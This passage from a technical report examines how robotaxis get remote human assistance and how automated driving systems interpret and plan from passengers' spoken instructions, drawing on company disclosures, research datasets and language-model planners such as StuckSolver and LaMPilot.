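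| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, tell the car to move or stop | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest lanes or paths, prompt a move at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Worst case 333 ms |

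Aurora and Nuro describe their remote staff's inputs so broadly that an outsider cannot tell whether the staff draw paths or only answer questions. Zoox is more specific about what its staff can see, which includes the car's planned actions. Seeing these should help them spot a bad plan before the car carries it out.

According to Markey's office, all seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites the school bus case in Austin as a reason for doubt. May Mobility's wording is the most useful because it specifies that its ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. A car that could only accept or reject suggestions would have to reject a good path because of one passing pedestrian.

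Motional also uses assistance to reduce the need for it, since paths that its staff have reviewed can become training data for the driving software. This training, along with better lane changing, may have contributed to the falling share of its requests that concern stationary obstacles.

All seven companies withheld how often their cars need help. May Mobility argued that the figures change quickly and that companies measure them differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo called them trade secrets but said that requests per mile had fallen materially. These are reasons to publish the figures with definitions and dates, because outsiders otherwise cannot check whether the need for help is falling.

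Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was more open in 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and the company put the rate at one session every four to five miles, Gizmodo reported. If the cars averaged 10 mph in city traffic, they had a session about every 27 minutes, and the average session lasted about 30 to 65 seconds.

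If Waymo's cars asked for help at the same rate as Cruise's, the four million miles they drive each week would produce about 900,000 requests. Waymo's 70 assistants, on duty round the clock, could answer them all if each request took no more than about 47 seconds. Waymo's cars may well ask far less often than Cruise's, but its staffing figures alone are not enough to establish this.

### Network delay and thinking time

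Markey's office considers network delay a serious safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that neither research nor any federal standard has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

The risk is easiest to see with a moving cyclist. The assistant's picture of the road is already slightly old when it arrives. It gets older while the assistant thinks, and older again while the advice travels back. If the cyclist rides at speed v, the distance covered in that time is:

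d = v × (t<sub>up</sub> + t<sub>think</sub> + t<sub>down</sub>)

At 18 km/h, a cyclist covers 5 metres every second. The table separates the network's contribution from the assistant's.

| Source of delay | Time | Distance the cyclist moves |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's network, US assistant, both directions | 0.3 s | 1.5 m |
| Motional's network, both directions | 0.38 s | 1.9 m |
| Waymo's network, assistant abroad, both directions | 0.5 s | 2.5 m |
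| Assistant thinks for 3 seconds | 3 s | 15 m |
| Assistant thinks for 10 seconds | 10 s | 50 m |
| Operator's time in the manhole simulation | 30 s | 150 m |

The assistant's thinking time matters far more than network delay. Moving a Waymo assistant from the United States to the Philippines lets the cyclist travel about 1 metre further, as much as a fifth of a second of extra thought would. In the manhole simulation, the operator took 26 seconds to understand the scene and change the limit, then 4 seconds to approve the trajectory. Even May Mobility's worst-case network delay would add only one second if it applied in both directions.

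Real answers, such as Waymo's, may be quicker than the simulated one. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes Cruise as saying it answered more than 98 per cent of sessions within 3 seconds, but this figure may only measure how quickly someone picked up the request. Many sessions were quick confirmations, but those that involved guiding the car through a difficult scene took longer.

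The calculation can overstate the delay, because the assistant's video keeps updating while they think. If they check the road again just before answering, only the time since that last look counts. But looking away from the cyclist, checking the path and pressing a button could easily take two seconds, in which the cyclist travels 10 metres. That is still four times as far as the cyclist travels during the delay on Waymo's slower connection.

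In remote driving, network delay matters much more, because the person has to keep correcting the car's course. A Tesla at its remote limit of 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres in 300 ms, before the remote driver has begun to react to the camera image. A car moving at the 2 mph of Waymo's prompt covers less than 30 centimetres in that time. The low speed limits therefore considerably reduce the risk.

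### Advice that arrives too late

Some answers stay true longer than others. Cones that close a lane may stand there all day, and an empty bag will still be empty in a minute, even if the wind has moved it, but an instruction to "go now" may be wrong within a second. So an assistant can safely take ten seconds to identify a bag, but the car has to judge for itself whether a cyclist has passed.

In a video cited in Waymo's letter, an assistant suggests a path, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the assistant suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so. Waymo chose the example, so it shows the intended behaviour but not how reliably the cars achieve it. Motional says its ADS also checks its surroundings when it carries out a manoeuvre, and Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on guidance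 that "conflicts with reality".

A time limit offers separate protection. May Mobility's software blocks expired commands, although the company does not say how long commands last. When the clock starts matters as much as how long it runs. Suppose advice lasts for five seconds after the assistant sends it. If the assistant had been studying a frozen image for twenty seconds, the car would accept advice based on a scene more than twenty seconds old. Starting the clock when the camera took the picture would prevent this, but it would also cause the car to reject careful answers about things that hadn't changed. A sensible system would probably let "the bag is empty" stay valid for longer than "the lane is clear".

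## Working out what a passenger means

A passenger gives instructions in ordinary speech, whereas a remote assistant usually picks a command from a menu or clicks on a map, which identifies the chosen lane or path. If the car has stopped behind a broken-down van and a passenger says "go round that one", the automated driving system (ADS) has to work out which vehicle the passenger means, which way to go round it, and whether the passenger expects the car to cross a solid line. A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later because the planner can carry out the wrong request without any error.

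### How an instruction can be unclear

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that researchers use words like "ambiguous" and "uncertain" inconsistently. In its examples, a robot told to pick up a toy car is uncertain when the car is out of view, whereas an instruction is ambiguous when it fits more than one object. Looking around may end the robot's uncertainty, but it won't help if the robot can already see two toy cars.

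The table sorts the problems that matter most when a passenger speaks to a self-driving car.

| What is unclear | What the passenger says | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Which object | "Go round that van" | The broken-down van, or the delivery van parked beyond it |
| Which place | "Pull in over there" | The bus stop, the driveway beside it, or the kerb after both |
| Which action | "Go round" | Pass in the next lane, or turn back and take another street |
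| How far permission extends | "Just go" | Drive over the bag, cross the solid line, or ignore whatever comes next as well |
| What the passenger wants | "I'm late" | Drive faster, change the route, or open the door so I can walk |
| Which words the passenger used | "Don't stop here", which the software hears as "stop here" | The opposite of the request |

"Just go" is probably the riskiest of these. The passenger has usually seen one harmless object, such as the bag, and wants the car to drive past it. If the software treats this as general permission, it may also relax its limits for the next obstacle, which the passenger has not seen. The safest interpretation is the narrowest one that gets the car moving, since the passenger can always speak again.

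Indirect requests require the car to guess more. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, built a system that infers what passengers want from their words, emotions, behaviour, personal attributes and situation, and turns the result into a goal for the planner. This could help a car choose a gentler route for someone who feels ill. It is less useful when the car is stuck, because a remark like "I'm late" doesn't tell the car how to get out. The car's best response may be to call a remote assistant sooner.

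Speech recognition adds its own errors, and losing one short word can reverse an instruction. The microphone also picks up speech not meant for the car, such as a passenger telling a friend on the phone to "go, go". *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested how well a driving system interpreted 138 English and Chinese commands, which included negations and off-topic remarks. The system identified manoeuvres nearly as accurately as OpenAI's GPT models and blocked all 23 unsafe requests without blocking any safe ones.

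### Linking words to things on the road

Grounding means linking words to objects and places. Suppose the passenger says "pull in behind that white van". Speech recognition turns this into text, and a language model picks out the action (pull in), the object (the white van) and the place (behind it). An object detector draws a box around each vehicle in the camera image. The software compares each box with the words to estimate how likely it is that the passenger meant that vehicle. If two white vans fit equally well, each gets 50 per cent. After choosing a van, the software estimates how far away it is and looks for a free stretch of kerb behind it to give the planner as a goal.

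Much of the research on grounding for cars starts from the *Talk2Car* dataset (Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues, 2019). Annotators watched 850 street videos from Boston and Singapore and typed 11,959 commands, each referring to an object they had chosen, such as an instruction to park behind a silver car. An image contains on average about four objects of the same category as the one the command refers to, so a word like "car" is rarely enough to identify it.

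A program passes the test if the area its box shares with the correct one is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Choosing a box at random succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and the best program in 2019 reached 50.5 per cent.

A program can have a serious weakness that its overall score doesn't show. When Deruyttere and colleagues blanked out the commands, one program scored 40.4 per cent, slightly better than its 38.7 per cent with them. It had apparently learned which objects annotators tended to choose and was making little use of the words. Such a car would often respond correctly to typical requests but ignore unusual ones.

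People also make mistakes when they describe what they see. One annotator wrote that "my mum" was on the right and walking closest to the car, but she was on the left. Software that searched only the right-hand side would miss her. A system does better if it treats "on the right" as a clue that other clues can outweigh.

Grounding has improved a lot since then. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Think Before You Drive* that a program called ThinkDeeper scored 76.6 per cent on Talk2Car. It estimates the depth of each part of the image, gives less weight to regions that do not fit the command, and predicts how the scene will develop before it chooses an object. The prediction helps with commands like "avoid the cyclist ahead", which refers to the cyclist the car is about to meet. Without the prediction step, the score on the team's own dataset fell from 77.3 to 68.3 per cent.

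ThinkDeeper also scored 75.3 per cent on 185 commands that Liao and colleagues had picked out as ambiguous. General-purpose models that take both images and text did much worse on Talk2Car. The best scored about 61 per cent, but the comparison included only models with downloadable weights. Even the best-scoring program picks the wrong object for nearly one command in four. These tests assume that every command has one right answer in the image, so a program gets no credit for detecting that a command could refer to either of two vans, although a car must detect this before it can request clarification.

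A passenger may also refer to something the front camera cannot see. Newer datasets use more sensors or several camera views. *Talk2Sensors* (2026) combines three types of sensor so that programs can locate objects in three dimensions.

Finding the object a passenger mentions does not always give the planner a destination. If the passenger asks to park behind a silver car, the destination is an empty piece of road. *Grounding Linguistic Commands to Navigable Regions* (2021) therefore added outlines of the areas where the car could go to the Talk2Car images. Many of the original commands were long or contained several actions, so the researchers also wrote simpler ones for a test set of 500 images. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, give "stop here by the person" as an example of a request with several plausible meanings. They argue that locating the person does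 not show that the resulting movement is safe. The car still has to decide how close to stop and on which side.

### Advice about what to do and where to look

*Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, by Kim, Misu and colleagues, uses a dataset from the Honda Research Institute. Their neural network takes camera images and a sentence of advice and predicts speed and steering without first choosing a box. The advice can be about what to do ("stop at the intersection") or what to notice ("there is a pedestrian crossing"). A passenger who says "it's only an empty bag" is giving the second type.

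They call these sentences advice because they think direct commands could cause trouble when a passenger is not paying full attention to the road. The network can also display a map of the image regions that influenced its output. If the passenger mentions roadworks and the cones are highlighted on the map, the passenger has some evidence that the car has taken the advice into account.

The dataset has 5,675 video clips of about 20 seconds each. Annotators described what the driver did and what the driver should have paid attention to, and the researchers turned the descriptions of actions into instructions, so "The driver went straight" became "go straight". The advice therefore came from people who had already seen the drive, and it nearly always matched what the driver did. A real passenger's advice can be wrong, but the dataset has few examples of wrong advice for training the network.

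Advice about what to notice reduced the typical error in predicted speed from 3.98 to 3.28 km/h. Advice about what to do reduced the steering error from 3.92 to 3.53 degrees, but slightly increased the speed error when the network was trained on that type alone. Kim and colleagues also trained the network to attend to the same things with or without advice. Its speed error was then 3.36 km/h without advice, so most of the benefit for speed came from training on advice and very little from receiving it during the drive.

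### What gaze and pointing could add

A cabin camera could show which way a passenger is looking or pointing when they say "that van". Talk2Car's commands contain only typed words, but Deruyttere and colleagues cite earlier work by Vasudevan, Dai and Van Gool that used language and human gaze to identify objects in video.

A passenger's gaze could help the car work out which object they mean. Suppose two white vans fit the passenger's words equally well, and passengers are four times as likely to look at the van they mean as at the other one. If the passenger looks at the left-hand van, the probability that they mean that van rises from 50 to 80 per cent, which still leaves a 20 per cent chance that they mean the other one.

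Pointing is useful when objects lie in different directions. If the software can measure the direction of a passenger's arm to within 5 degrees either way, the possible targets 20 metres ahead cover a strip about 3.5 metres wide, or one lane. That is enough to tell a van in the left-hand lane from one in the right-hand lane, but not to distinguish two vans parked one behind the other, which lie in almost the same direction. Passengers also glance at things they are not talking about, so the software should use gaze to adjust the probability of each target but not to choose one by itself.

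### Confirming and clarifying

If the car is still unsure, it can ask the passenger to choose ("The van in front, or the one by the bakery?") or to confirm its best guess ("You want me to pull in behind the front van, is that right?"). Offering a choice works better when two readings are equally likely, because the passenger would answer "no" to a confirmation half the time, and the car might then have to ask another question. If one reading is far more likely, a confirmation is quicker to answer.

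Robots have asked clarifying questions for some time. Deruyttere and colleagues describe a robot arm that asks a question if more than one object fits a command. The hard part is knowing when to ask. *CLARA* (2023) sorts commands into certain, ambiguous and infeasible by measuring how uncertain a language model is about what to do. In one failure, someone told a cooking robot to make "something delicious". The uncertainty score was 1.22, just under the threshold of 1.24, so the robot treated the request as clear and reached for the bacon. The system also struggled when a command lacked two pieces of information, asking about only one. A car could have the same trouble with "stop over there by that van" if it was unclear which van and which side of the road the passenger meant.

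*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that always checks its interpretation of a request with the passenger. Speech recognition software transcribes the request, and a language model restates it as one of three commands: drive faster, drive more carefully, or stop. The taxi asks "is this correct?" and acts only after the passenger agrees. If the taxi later has to do something that conflicts with the request, such as slowing for a red light after a request to go faster, another part of the system explains why.

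This design makes misunderstandings easier to control because the driving software only has to handle three commands, and the passenger can reject a wrong one before it takes effect. In a test with 33 direct and indirect requests, the language model got 32 right and always produced a question in the correct format. Its only mistake was classifying a request to stop as a request to drive more carefully. The test included only 11 stop requests, so the true error rate for these requests could be much higher or lower.

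But the commands don't cover most of what a passenger could say to help a stuck car. The simulated road has one lane in each direction, and the taxi can only change its speed, so no command matches "go round the van". None matches "it's only a bag" either. Because the language model must choose one of the three commands, it might turn either remark into "drive faster", and the passenger would have to say no and still be stuck. A larger set of commands would let passengers say more but also give the software more ways to misunderstand them.

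Always asking also works poorly for an emergency stop, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres during a three-second exchange. Slowing down at once and asking afterwards would be better, since an unnecessary stop can be undone if the road behind is clear.

Confirmation depends on people noticing mistakes, and even experts miss some. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026), four trained users instructed a simulated household robot. The robot displayed its plan after each command, and the users could approve or correct it. They corrected about 20 per cent of the plans, but a later check found that they had also approved some wrong ones. The users were co-authors of the study and knew the system well, so a tired or hurried passenger will probably approve more mistakes.

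### Instructions that change during the drive

*DOROTHIE*, by Ma, VanDerPloeg and colleagues, used a driving simulator to study what happens when passengers change their minds or road conditions change. Forty participants talked to what they thought was a self-driving car, but a researcher was secretly controlling it. A second researcher blocked roads, added fog or changed the destination during the drive. The team recorded 183 sessions with 8,415 utterances.

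In one session, the participant is heading for Ikea when they get a message that the store is closed. They ask for different turns and a U-turn without naming a new destination, so the researcher playing the car asks whether they are still going to Ikea and learns that they are now going to Seven Eleven. Later the researcher says the car has arrived, and the participant tells it to move forward a little. Each instruction makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A car that followed the new turns but kept Ikea as its destination would soon try to turn back.

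Participants gave more instructions when the destination changed, and fewer instructions but more information when the weather or the road changed. During weather and road changes, the researcher playing the car also explained more and asked for help more often. This suggests that a stuck car should be able to use facts as well as commands. If a passenger says "there's a tree down", the car should be able to update its model of the road without waiting for the passenger to suggest a route.

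Ma and colleagues then trained a model to identify what participants were doing when they spoke, such as giving an instruction or asking a question, and to predict the car's next action. The table compares this model with a language model trained on the same sessions, and with versions of the model given less information. All figures are for towns that appeared in training.

| Model | Identified the type of utterance | Predicted the next action |
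|---|---|---|
| Full model | 40.9% | 41.2% |
| Without the car's past actions | 30.5% | 27.6% |
| Without past camera images | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| Without hand-checked transcripts | 39.8% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 66.8% | 32.4% |

The language model was much better at recognising the purpose of what people said, but worse at predicting what the car should do. The full model relied heavily on the record of the car's past actions and hardly at all on past camera images, so it had learned little about linking words to the scene. Doing without the hand-checked transcripts made no clear difference, but this is only limited reassurance about speech recognition because the model was often wrong anyway. The test also supplied the correct history of actions at every step, whereas on the road the history would include the car's own mistakes. *DriVLMe* (2024) later used the same recordings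 to build a driving agent around a large language model, which receives the planned route as well as the dialogue, video and past actions.

Newer language models still often misinterpret interruptions. In the household robot study, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini correctly interpreted 74 per cent of new commands given after the robot had successfully finished a task, 50 per cent of those that interrupted a plan, and 42 per cent of those given after the previous action had failed. The last case is the closest to a stuck car, whose passenger speaks up because the plan isn't working. The last two groups contained only about 40 commands each. Scoring also required an exact match, so the figures may understate how often the robot would have done something acceptable.

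Stoyanchev and colleagues improved how a language model handled interruptions by letting it answer "continue the old plan from here" and having ordinary software fill in the remaining steps. Without this option, GPT-5-mini scored only 24 per cent on interruptions. A car could similarly keep its route and change only the next manoeuvre when a passenger says "use the other lane".

*Voice Agents* (2026) points out that understanding a correction is useful only if the software updates the plan in time. If the passenger says "no, the other van" before the car moves, the software can replace the goal. If the car is already halfway into the next lane, it may have to finish the lane change or find a safe way back first. The review found limited direct evidence on the whole process, from hearing a spoken correction to making a new plan and cancelling the old one.

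### When to ask and when to act

A car that never asks will sometimes do the wrong thing, and one that always asks wastes time. A simple rule is to ask when the probability of misreading the passenger, multiplied by the cost of the wrong action, is greater than the cost of asking:

p<sub>misread</sub> × C<sub>wrong</sub> > C<sub>ask</sub>

Suppose the car is 80 per cent sure which van the passenger means, and asking takes 8 seconds. If choosing the wrong van would waste 30 seconds, the expected loss from not asking is 0.2 × 30 = 6 seconds, so the car should act without asking. If the wrong choice would put the car in the oncoming lane, and its designers treat that risk as equal to 600 seconds of delay, the expected loss is 0.2 × 600 = 120 seconds, so the car should ask.

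The table applies the rule to four mistakes. The consequences of the first are based on speeds from the taxi simulation, where "drive faster" would save only about 15 seconds on a ten-minute trip. The consequences of the other three are illustrative.

| Possible mistake | Cost if wrong | Expected loss at 20% doubt | Ask if doubt exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving carefully when the passenger wanted to go faster | 15 s | 3 s | 53% |
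| Going to the wrong van | 30 s | 6 s | 27% |
| Turning into the wrong street | 120 s | 24 s | 7% |
| Entering the oncoming lane | 600 s | 120 s | 1.3% |

The rule works only if the car accurately estimates how likely it is to be wrong. If it estimates a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that would put it in the oncoming lane, it calculates an expected loss of 6 seconds and does not ask. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 120 seconds. Average scores on a test like Talk2Car are not enough to set these estimates, because a program that is right three times out of four overall may have almost no chance of error on one command and a high chance on another.

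The rule also assumes that a question always clears up the misunderstanding. If passengers catch only three out of four mistakes, a question prevents only three quarters of the expected loss. With 20 per cent doubt and a mistake that would waste 45 seconds, the expected loss is 9 seconds. An 8-second question would save only 6.75 seconds on average, so the car should act without asking, even though the expected loss is longer than the question. A question about the oncoming lane would still save 90 seconds, although a "yes" from the passenger does not establish that the lane is clear.

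The downside of asking varies too. Eight seconds matter more when traffic is building up behind the car, and a sleeping passenger may not answer at all. If the car has to wait anyway, for a red light or a gap in the traffic, asking has almost no downside and is worthwhile even when the car's interpretation is fairly certain.

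## Turning an instruction into a behaviour plan

Once the software has worked out that a passenger wants to go round a broken-down car on the left, it needs a behaviour plan, an ordered list of manoeuvres that the automated driving system (ADS) can execute. In several research systems, a large language model chooses manoeuvres, such as "change to the left-hand lane", from a fixed set. Conventional software then does the driving, with a planner computing the trajectory for each manoeuvre. The language model can still choose the wrong manoeuvre.

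### How StuckSolver builds a plan

Bao and Li built StuckSolver on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, without further training. StuckSolver is an add-on to an existing ADS, which in their tests was the Behavior Agent, a simple rule-based driver that comes with the CARLA driving simulator. The Behavior Agent has no perception system, so they added a camera, lidar and position sensors.

The language model uses the camera image and object measurements to check whether the car is stuck. It also receives a text description of the car's state, the current and neighbouring lanes, and points on the road where a new route could start. The planning software gives it a list of the manoeuvres available at that moment, such as following the car in front, keeping to the lane or changing lanes.

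If the passenger has not spoken, the model checks whether the car is stuck and, if it is, produces a plan that must be safe and legal. If the passenger has spoken, the model skips this check, works out what the passenger wants, and turns that into a plan. In both cases, it then decides whether the car needs a new route to reach its destination.

Because the model skips the test, a passenger can also influence a car that isn't stuck. In one of Bao and Li's scenes, the car is moving slowly behind two cyclists and the passenger tells it to overtake. StuckSolver checks that the traffic allows it to do so safely, then plans a change to the left-hand lane. However, Bao and Li state the requirement for a safe and legal plan only for the case without guidance.

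StuckSolver's output has four fields: the list of manoeuvres, the reason for them, whether the car needs a new route, and where that route should start. The list replaces the planner's decision, and the control software carries out the manoeuvres in order.

### The paper bag, step by step

Suppose the passenger stuck behind the broken-down car says, "That's only a paper bag, go round the car on the left." The sentence contains a fact about the bag and a request for an action. StuckSolver could turn it into output like this:

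| Field | Possible value |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvres | Left lane change, lane keeping, right lane change |
| Reason | The car in front has broken down, and the passenger says the object on the left is a paper bag |
| New route needed? | Yes |
| Start of new route | A point in the left-hand lane |

The car needs a new route because the old one runs along the right-hand lane. A planner that kept to the old route might steer back to the right before passing the broken-down car.

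The list gives the order of the manoeuvres but not the conditions for starting or finishing them, so the software that carries them out has to supply these. On this street, they might be:

| Step | Condition for starting | Condition for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane change | The line is broken, the nearest car in the left-hand lane is at least 64 metres back, there is room to steer out, and the ADS accepts that it can drive over the bag | The car is in the middle of the left-hand lane |
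| Lane keeping | Nothing except the bag lies ahead | The car's rear is 10 metres past the broken-down car |
| Right lane change | The right-hand lane is clear ahead, alongside and behind | The car is in the middle of the right-hand lane |

The 64 metres assume that a car in the left-hand lane is approaching at 50 km/h, or v = 13.9 metres per second, and that the self-driving car accelerates from rest at a = 1.5 metres per second squared. The approaching car will not have to brake if it starts at least this far back:

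d = v² / 2a = 13.9² / 3 ≈ 64 metres

A slow language model should not decide when to start this manoeuvre. StuckSolver takes 2.8 seconds on average to answer, and the approaching car travels 39 metres in that time. A car that was 100 metres back when the camera took the picture is only 61 metres back when the plan arrives, which is too close. The ADS therefore has to check the gap again just before it moves.

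The fact about the bag is harder to use, because none of StuckSolver's four fields can correct the car's list of objects. The passenger's remark can appear in the reason, but the control software does not act on it. If that software still treats the bag as solid, the car will change lanes and stop again. If the software ignores obstacles while carrying out the plan, the car will get past the bag but could also hit something solid.

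There may be a problem even earlier, since the planning software supplies StuckSolver's list of available manoeuvres and may have left out the lane change because of the bag. Bao and Li use the bag to explain immobilisation, but they do not describe a test with one or say how their system would handle it. A fifth field could solve the problem by marking this particular object as one the ADS can drive over, without relaxing its limits for any other.

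### What the Bench2Drive test measured

Bao and Li tested StuckSolver on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes that each contain one difficult situation. The set has five routes for each of 44 types of situation (*Bench2Drive-Plan*, 2026). Most planners do badly on accidents, roadworks, junctions without traffic lights and pulling out of a parking space, all situations in which a car could easily get stuck.

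A route counts as a success if the car finishes it in time with no violation other than driving too slowly. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by a factor that falls with each violation. A car that completes 80 per cent of a route with a factor of 0.5 scores 40.

| System | Driving score | Success rate | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior Agent alone | 48.7 | 18.2% | 40 |
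| With StuckSolver | 65.2 | 36.3% | 80 |
| With StuckSolver and passenger guidance | 70.9 | 50.0% | 110 |

Even without any guidance, StuckSolver doubled the number of successful routes. It probably also got the car further on some routes that it still failed. Its driving score rose by 16.5 points on average, or about 3,600 points in total over 220 routes. The 40 extra successes could account for the whole gain only if each added about 91 points, which is unlikely because the average score was already 49.

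Guidance added another 30 successes, although Bao and Li gave it on only 33 routes, about 15 per cent of the total. If all the extra successes came from guided routes, nearly every intervention turned a failure into a success. However, the researchers played the passenger themselves and chose when to speak. An ordinary passenger would sometimes speak unnecessarily, or say nothing when the car needed help.

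Bao and Li also did not test wrong guidance. They say their suggestions were not always the best possible, but a clumsy suggestion is much less dangerous than telling the car to pull out in front of a motorcycle. A better test would use passengers who do not know the system, include some wrong guidance, and report results for guided routes separately.

The success rate does not measure how often StuckSolver freed a stuck car. A car that gets past an obstacle and then runs a red light still fails the route, and some of the Behavior Agent's failures may have been unrelated to getting stuck. Bao and Li do not report how many times the car got stuck or how long it took to get moving again.

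They also report a small improvement in comfort, from 43.7 to 46.7 without guidance and 47.3 with it. This is weak evidence of a more comfortable ride. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still, so a stuck car would score well. Across eight driving models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

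The best system in Bao and Li's comparison, Raw2Drive, had a driving score of 71.4 and a success rate of 50.2 per cent. StuckSolver matched it only with guidance. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, lists two systems that have since done better, one with a driving score of 78.0 and another with a success rate of 57.7 per cent. StuckSolver used a simple base agent and a language model that is now more than two years old, so its scores are not a good guide to what the same design could do today, and its improvement over the base agent is more informative.

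### Writing the plan as a program

A short program can include the conditions that StuckSolver's list leaves out. *LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model descriptions of ready-made driving functions, such as detecting the car in front or setting a target lane. Given a passenger's instruction and a description of the traffic, the model writes a Python program that calls these functions. Conventional planning and control software runs inside the functions, so the language model does not have to react to every movement on the road.

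In one example, the passenger asks the self-driving car to pass the car in front using the right-hand lane. The program checks that there is a right-hand lane and a car in front, and alerts the passenger if either is missing. It then keeps checking whether the right-hand lane is safe to enter, and the self-driving car continues as normal until it is. After the lane change, the program sets the target speed to 1.5 times the other car's speed until the self-driving car has passed it.

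A programmer can find several problems by reading this. The other car is travelling at 31.1 metres per second, or 112 km/h, so the target speed, which is 1.5 times that, is 168 km/h unless one of the driving functions limits it. If the other car had broken down, the target speed would be zero, and the self-driving car could change lanes and then stop beside the car it was meant to pass. The program also has no time limit, so the self-driving car could wait for ever if the lane never became safe to enter.

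This program may work well on a motorway, but Ma and Cui's team did not write it for a stuck car. The system can save successful programs and reuse them in similar situations, so somebody has to decide how similar the situations must be. "Go round the car in front" means much the same to a passenger whether that car is moving or stopped, but a program that works for a moving car may not work for a stopped one.

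The team tested several language models on simulated motorways and junctions, with 60 seconds for each task. The table shows the results for GPT-4 and for a human driver who used the arrow keys.

| Driver | Tasks completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with no example programs | 72.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4 with three example programs | 84.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4 with programs saved after human feedback | 92.7% | 0.9% |
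| Human | 98.0% | 0% |

About half of the tasks in the full dataset involved only changing speed or following distance, and overtaking made up 8 per cent. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the system follows ordinary instructions than of how well it escapes from behind an obstacle. The collisions also show that some dangerous programs got past both the language model, which was supposed to reject unsafe requests, and the safety limits in the driving functions.

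In *Learning Autonomous Driving Tasks via Human Feedbacks with Large Language Models*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) let people correct a program after watching it drive. In one case, a person complained that the car should have slowed down while turning left. A language model changed the program so that the car turned at 90 per cent of the speed limit. The person said this was still too fast, and the model reduced it to 70 per cent. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, those speeds would be 45 and 35 km/h.

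When the person was satisfied, the system saved the program for later use. With 50 saved programs, the planner had a driving score of 65.4 on CARLA test routes, compared with 17.3 with three examples and 0.0 with none. These routes differ from Bench2Drive's, so the score cannot be compared with StuckSolver's. The simulator also gave the planner exact traffic information, which removed the kind of perception error that leaves a car stuck behind a paper bag.

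One of its failures began with the car standing 6.8 metres behind a stationary vehicle. The program kept the car stopped if a stationary vehicle was less than 5 metres ahead, and otherwise made it drive off at the speed limit. At 6.8 metres, the car could therefore set off and hit the vehicle in front. The mistake is easy to find in the code because the program checks the distance only once, but it would be much harder to find in a neural network that outputs steering and speed.

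Feedback can also make a program worse. The researchers found that people sometimes gave incorrect feedback that could endanger other road users. The risk is greater when the system saves the resulting program, because one passenger's bad advice could affect later trips. Passengers may be able to judge whether a turn felt too fast, but few could check the code generated from their feedback.

### Scheduling several planners

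In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) also had a language model write code, but limited what the code could do. Their system has five motion planners, one each for keeping to the lane, changing lanes left, changing lanes right, accelerating and braking. The language model turns an instruction into a sequence of these manoeuvres. If a passenger says "I feel unsafe", for example, the car might change to the left-hand lane, accelerate and then stay in that lane.

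The model then writes a script that sets a trigger for each switch from one planner to the next. For example, the script might switch from braking to a right lane change when the gap in the right-hand lane exceeds 20 metres. The script checks for these conditions while the active planner keeps recalculating the trajectory from the latest positions of the surrounding traffic. The car needs to query the language model only once, even if it has to wait for a gap.

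For the broken-down car, the script could keep braking until the left-hand lane was clear for 64 metres, switch to the left lane change, and then switch to lane keeping when the self-driving car reached the middle of the new lane. If an approaching car suddenly sped up, the lane-change planner could respond without waiting for another answer from the language model.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,050 instructions, each paired with a traffic scene that a simulator reconstructed from real driving data. About 70 per cent of the instructions involved moving sideways, by changing lanes, overtaking or pulling over. The table compares their script with two other ways of using a language model.

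| Method | Instructions carried out | Scenes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One script that schedules five planners | 84% | 99% |
| Language model chooses a planner every second | 51% | 92% |
| Language model changes the goals of a trajectory generator | 28% | 82% |

The method that chose a planner every second sometimes failed to account for manoeuvres it had already completed and changed lanes again unnecessarily. A script avoids this because its order is fixed. All three methods received the same sequences of manoeuvres, so the comparison measures how well they carried out a sequence, not how well they interpreted what the passenger wanted. In a separate test, the language model identified the passenger's intention 86 per cent of the time with a description of the traffic and 78 per cent without one.

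The collision figures are useful for comparing methods, but they do not measure real-world accident rates. When Liu and colleagues replayed the original human drivers' trips in the simulator, only 86 per cent of the scenes were free of collisions.

Delaying the language model's answer made the car less likely to complete an instruction but had little effect on safety. This is the intended result, because the planners keep avoiding collisions while the car waits for the script. However, a script can react only to events for which it has triggers. For example, a trigger that measures gaps will not help if the driver of the broken-down car gets out and starts directing traffic.

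### Predicting what each manoeuvre will lead to

*Jev with Foresight* handles changing traffic by choosing every half-second whether to change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before. Its decision model, Jev, takes about 0.13 seconds to give a probability for each of a set of fixed answers instead of writing text. For each possible action, a second model predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds, and ordinary code turns the predictions into short warnings such as "collision within 1.5 s".

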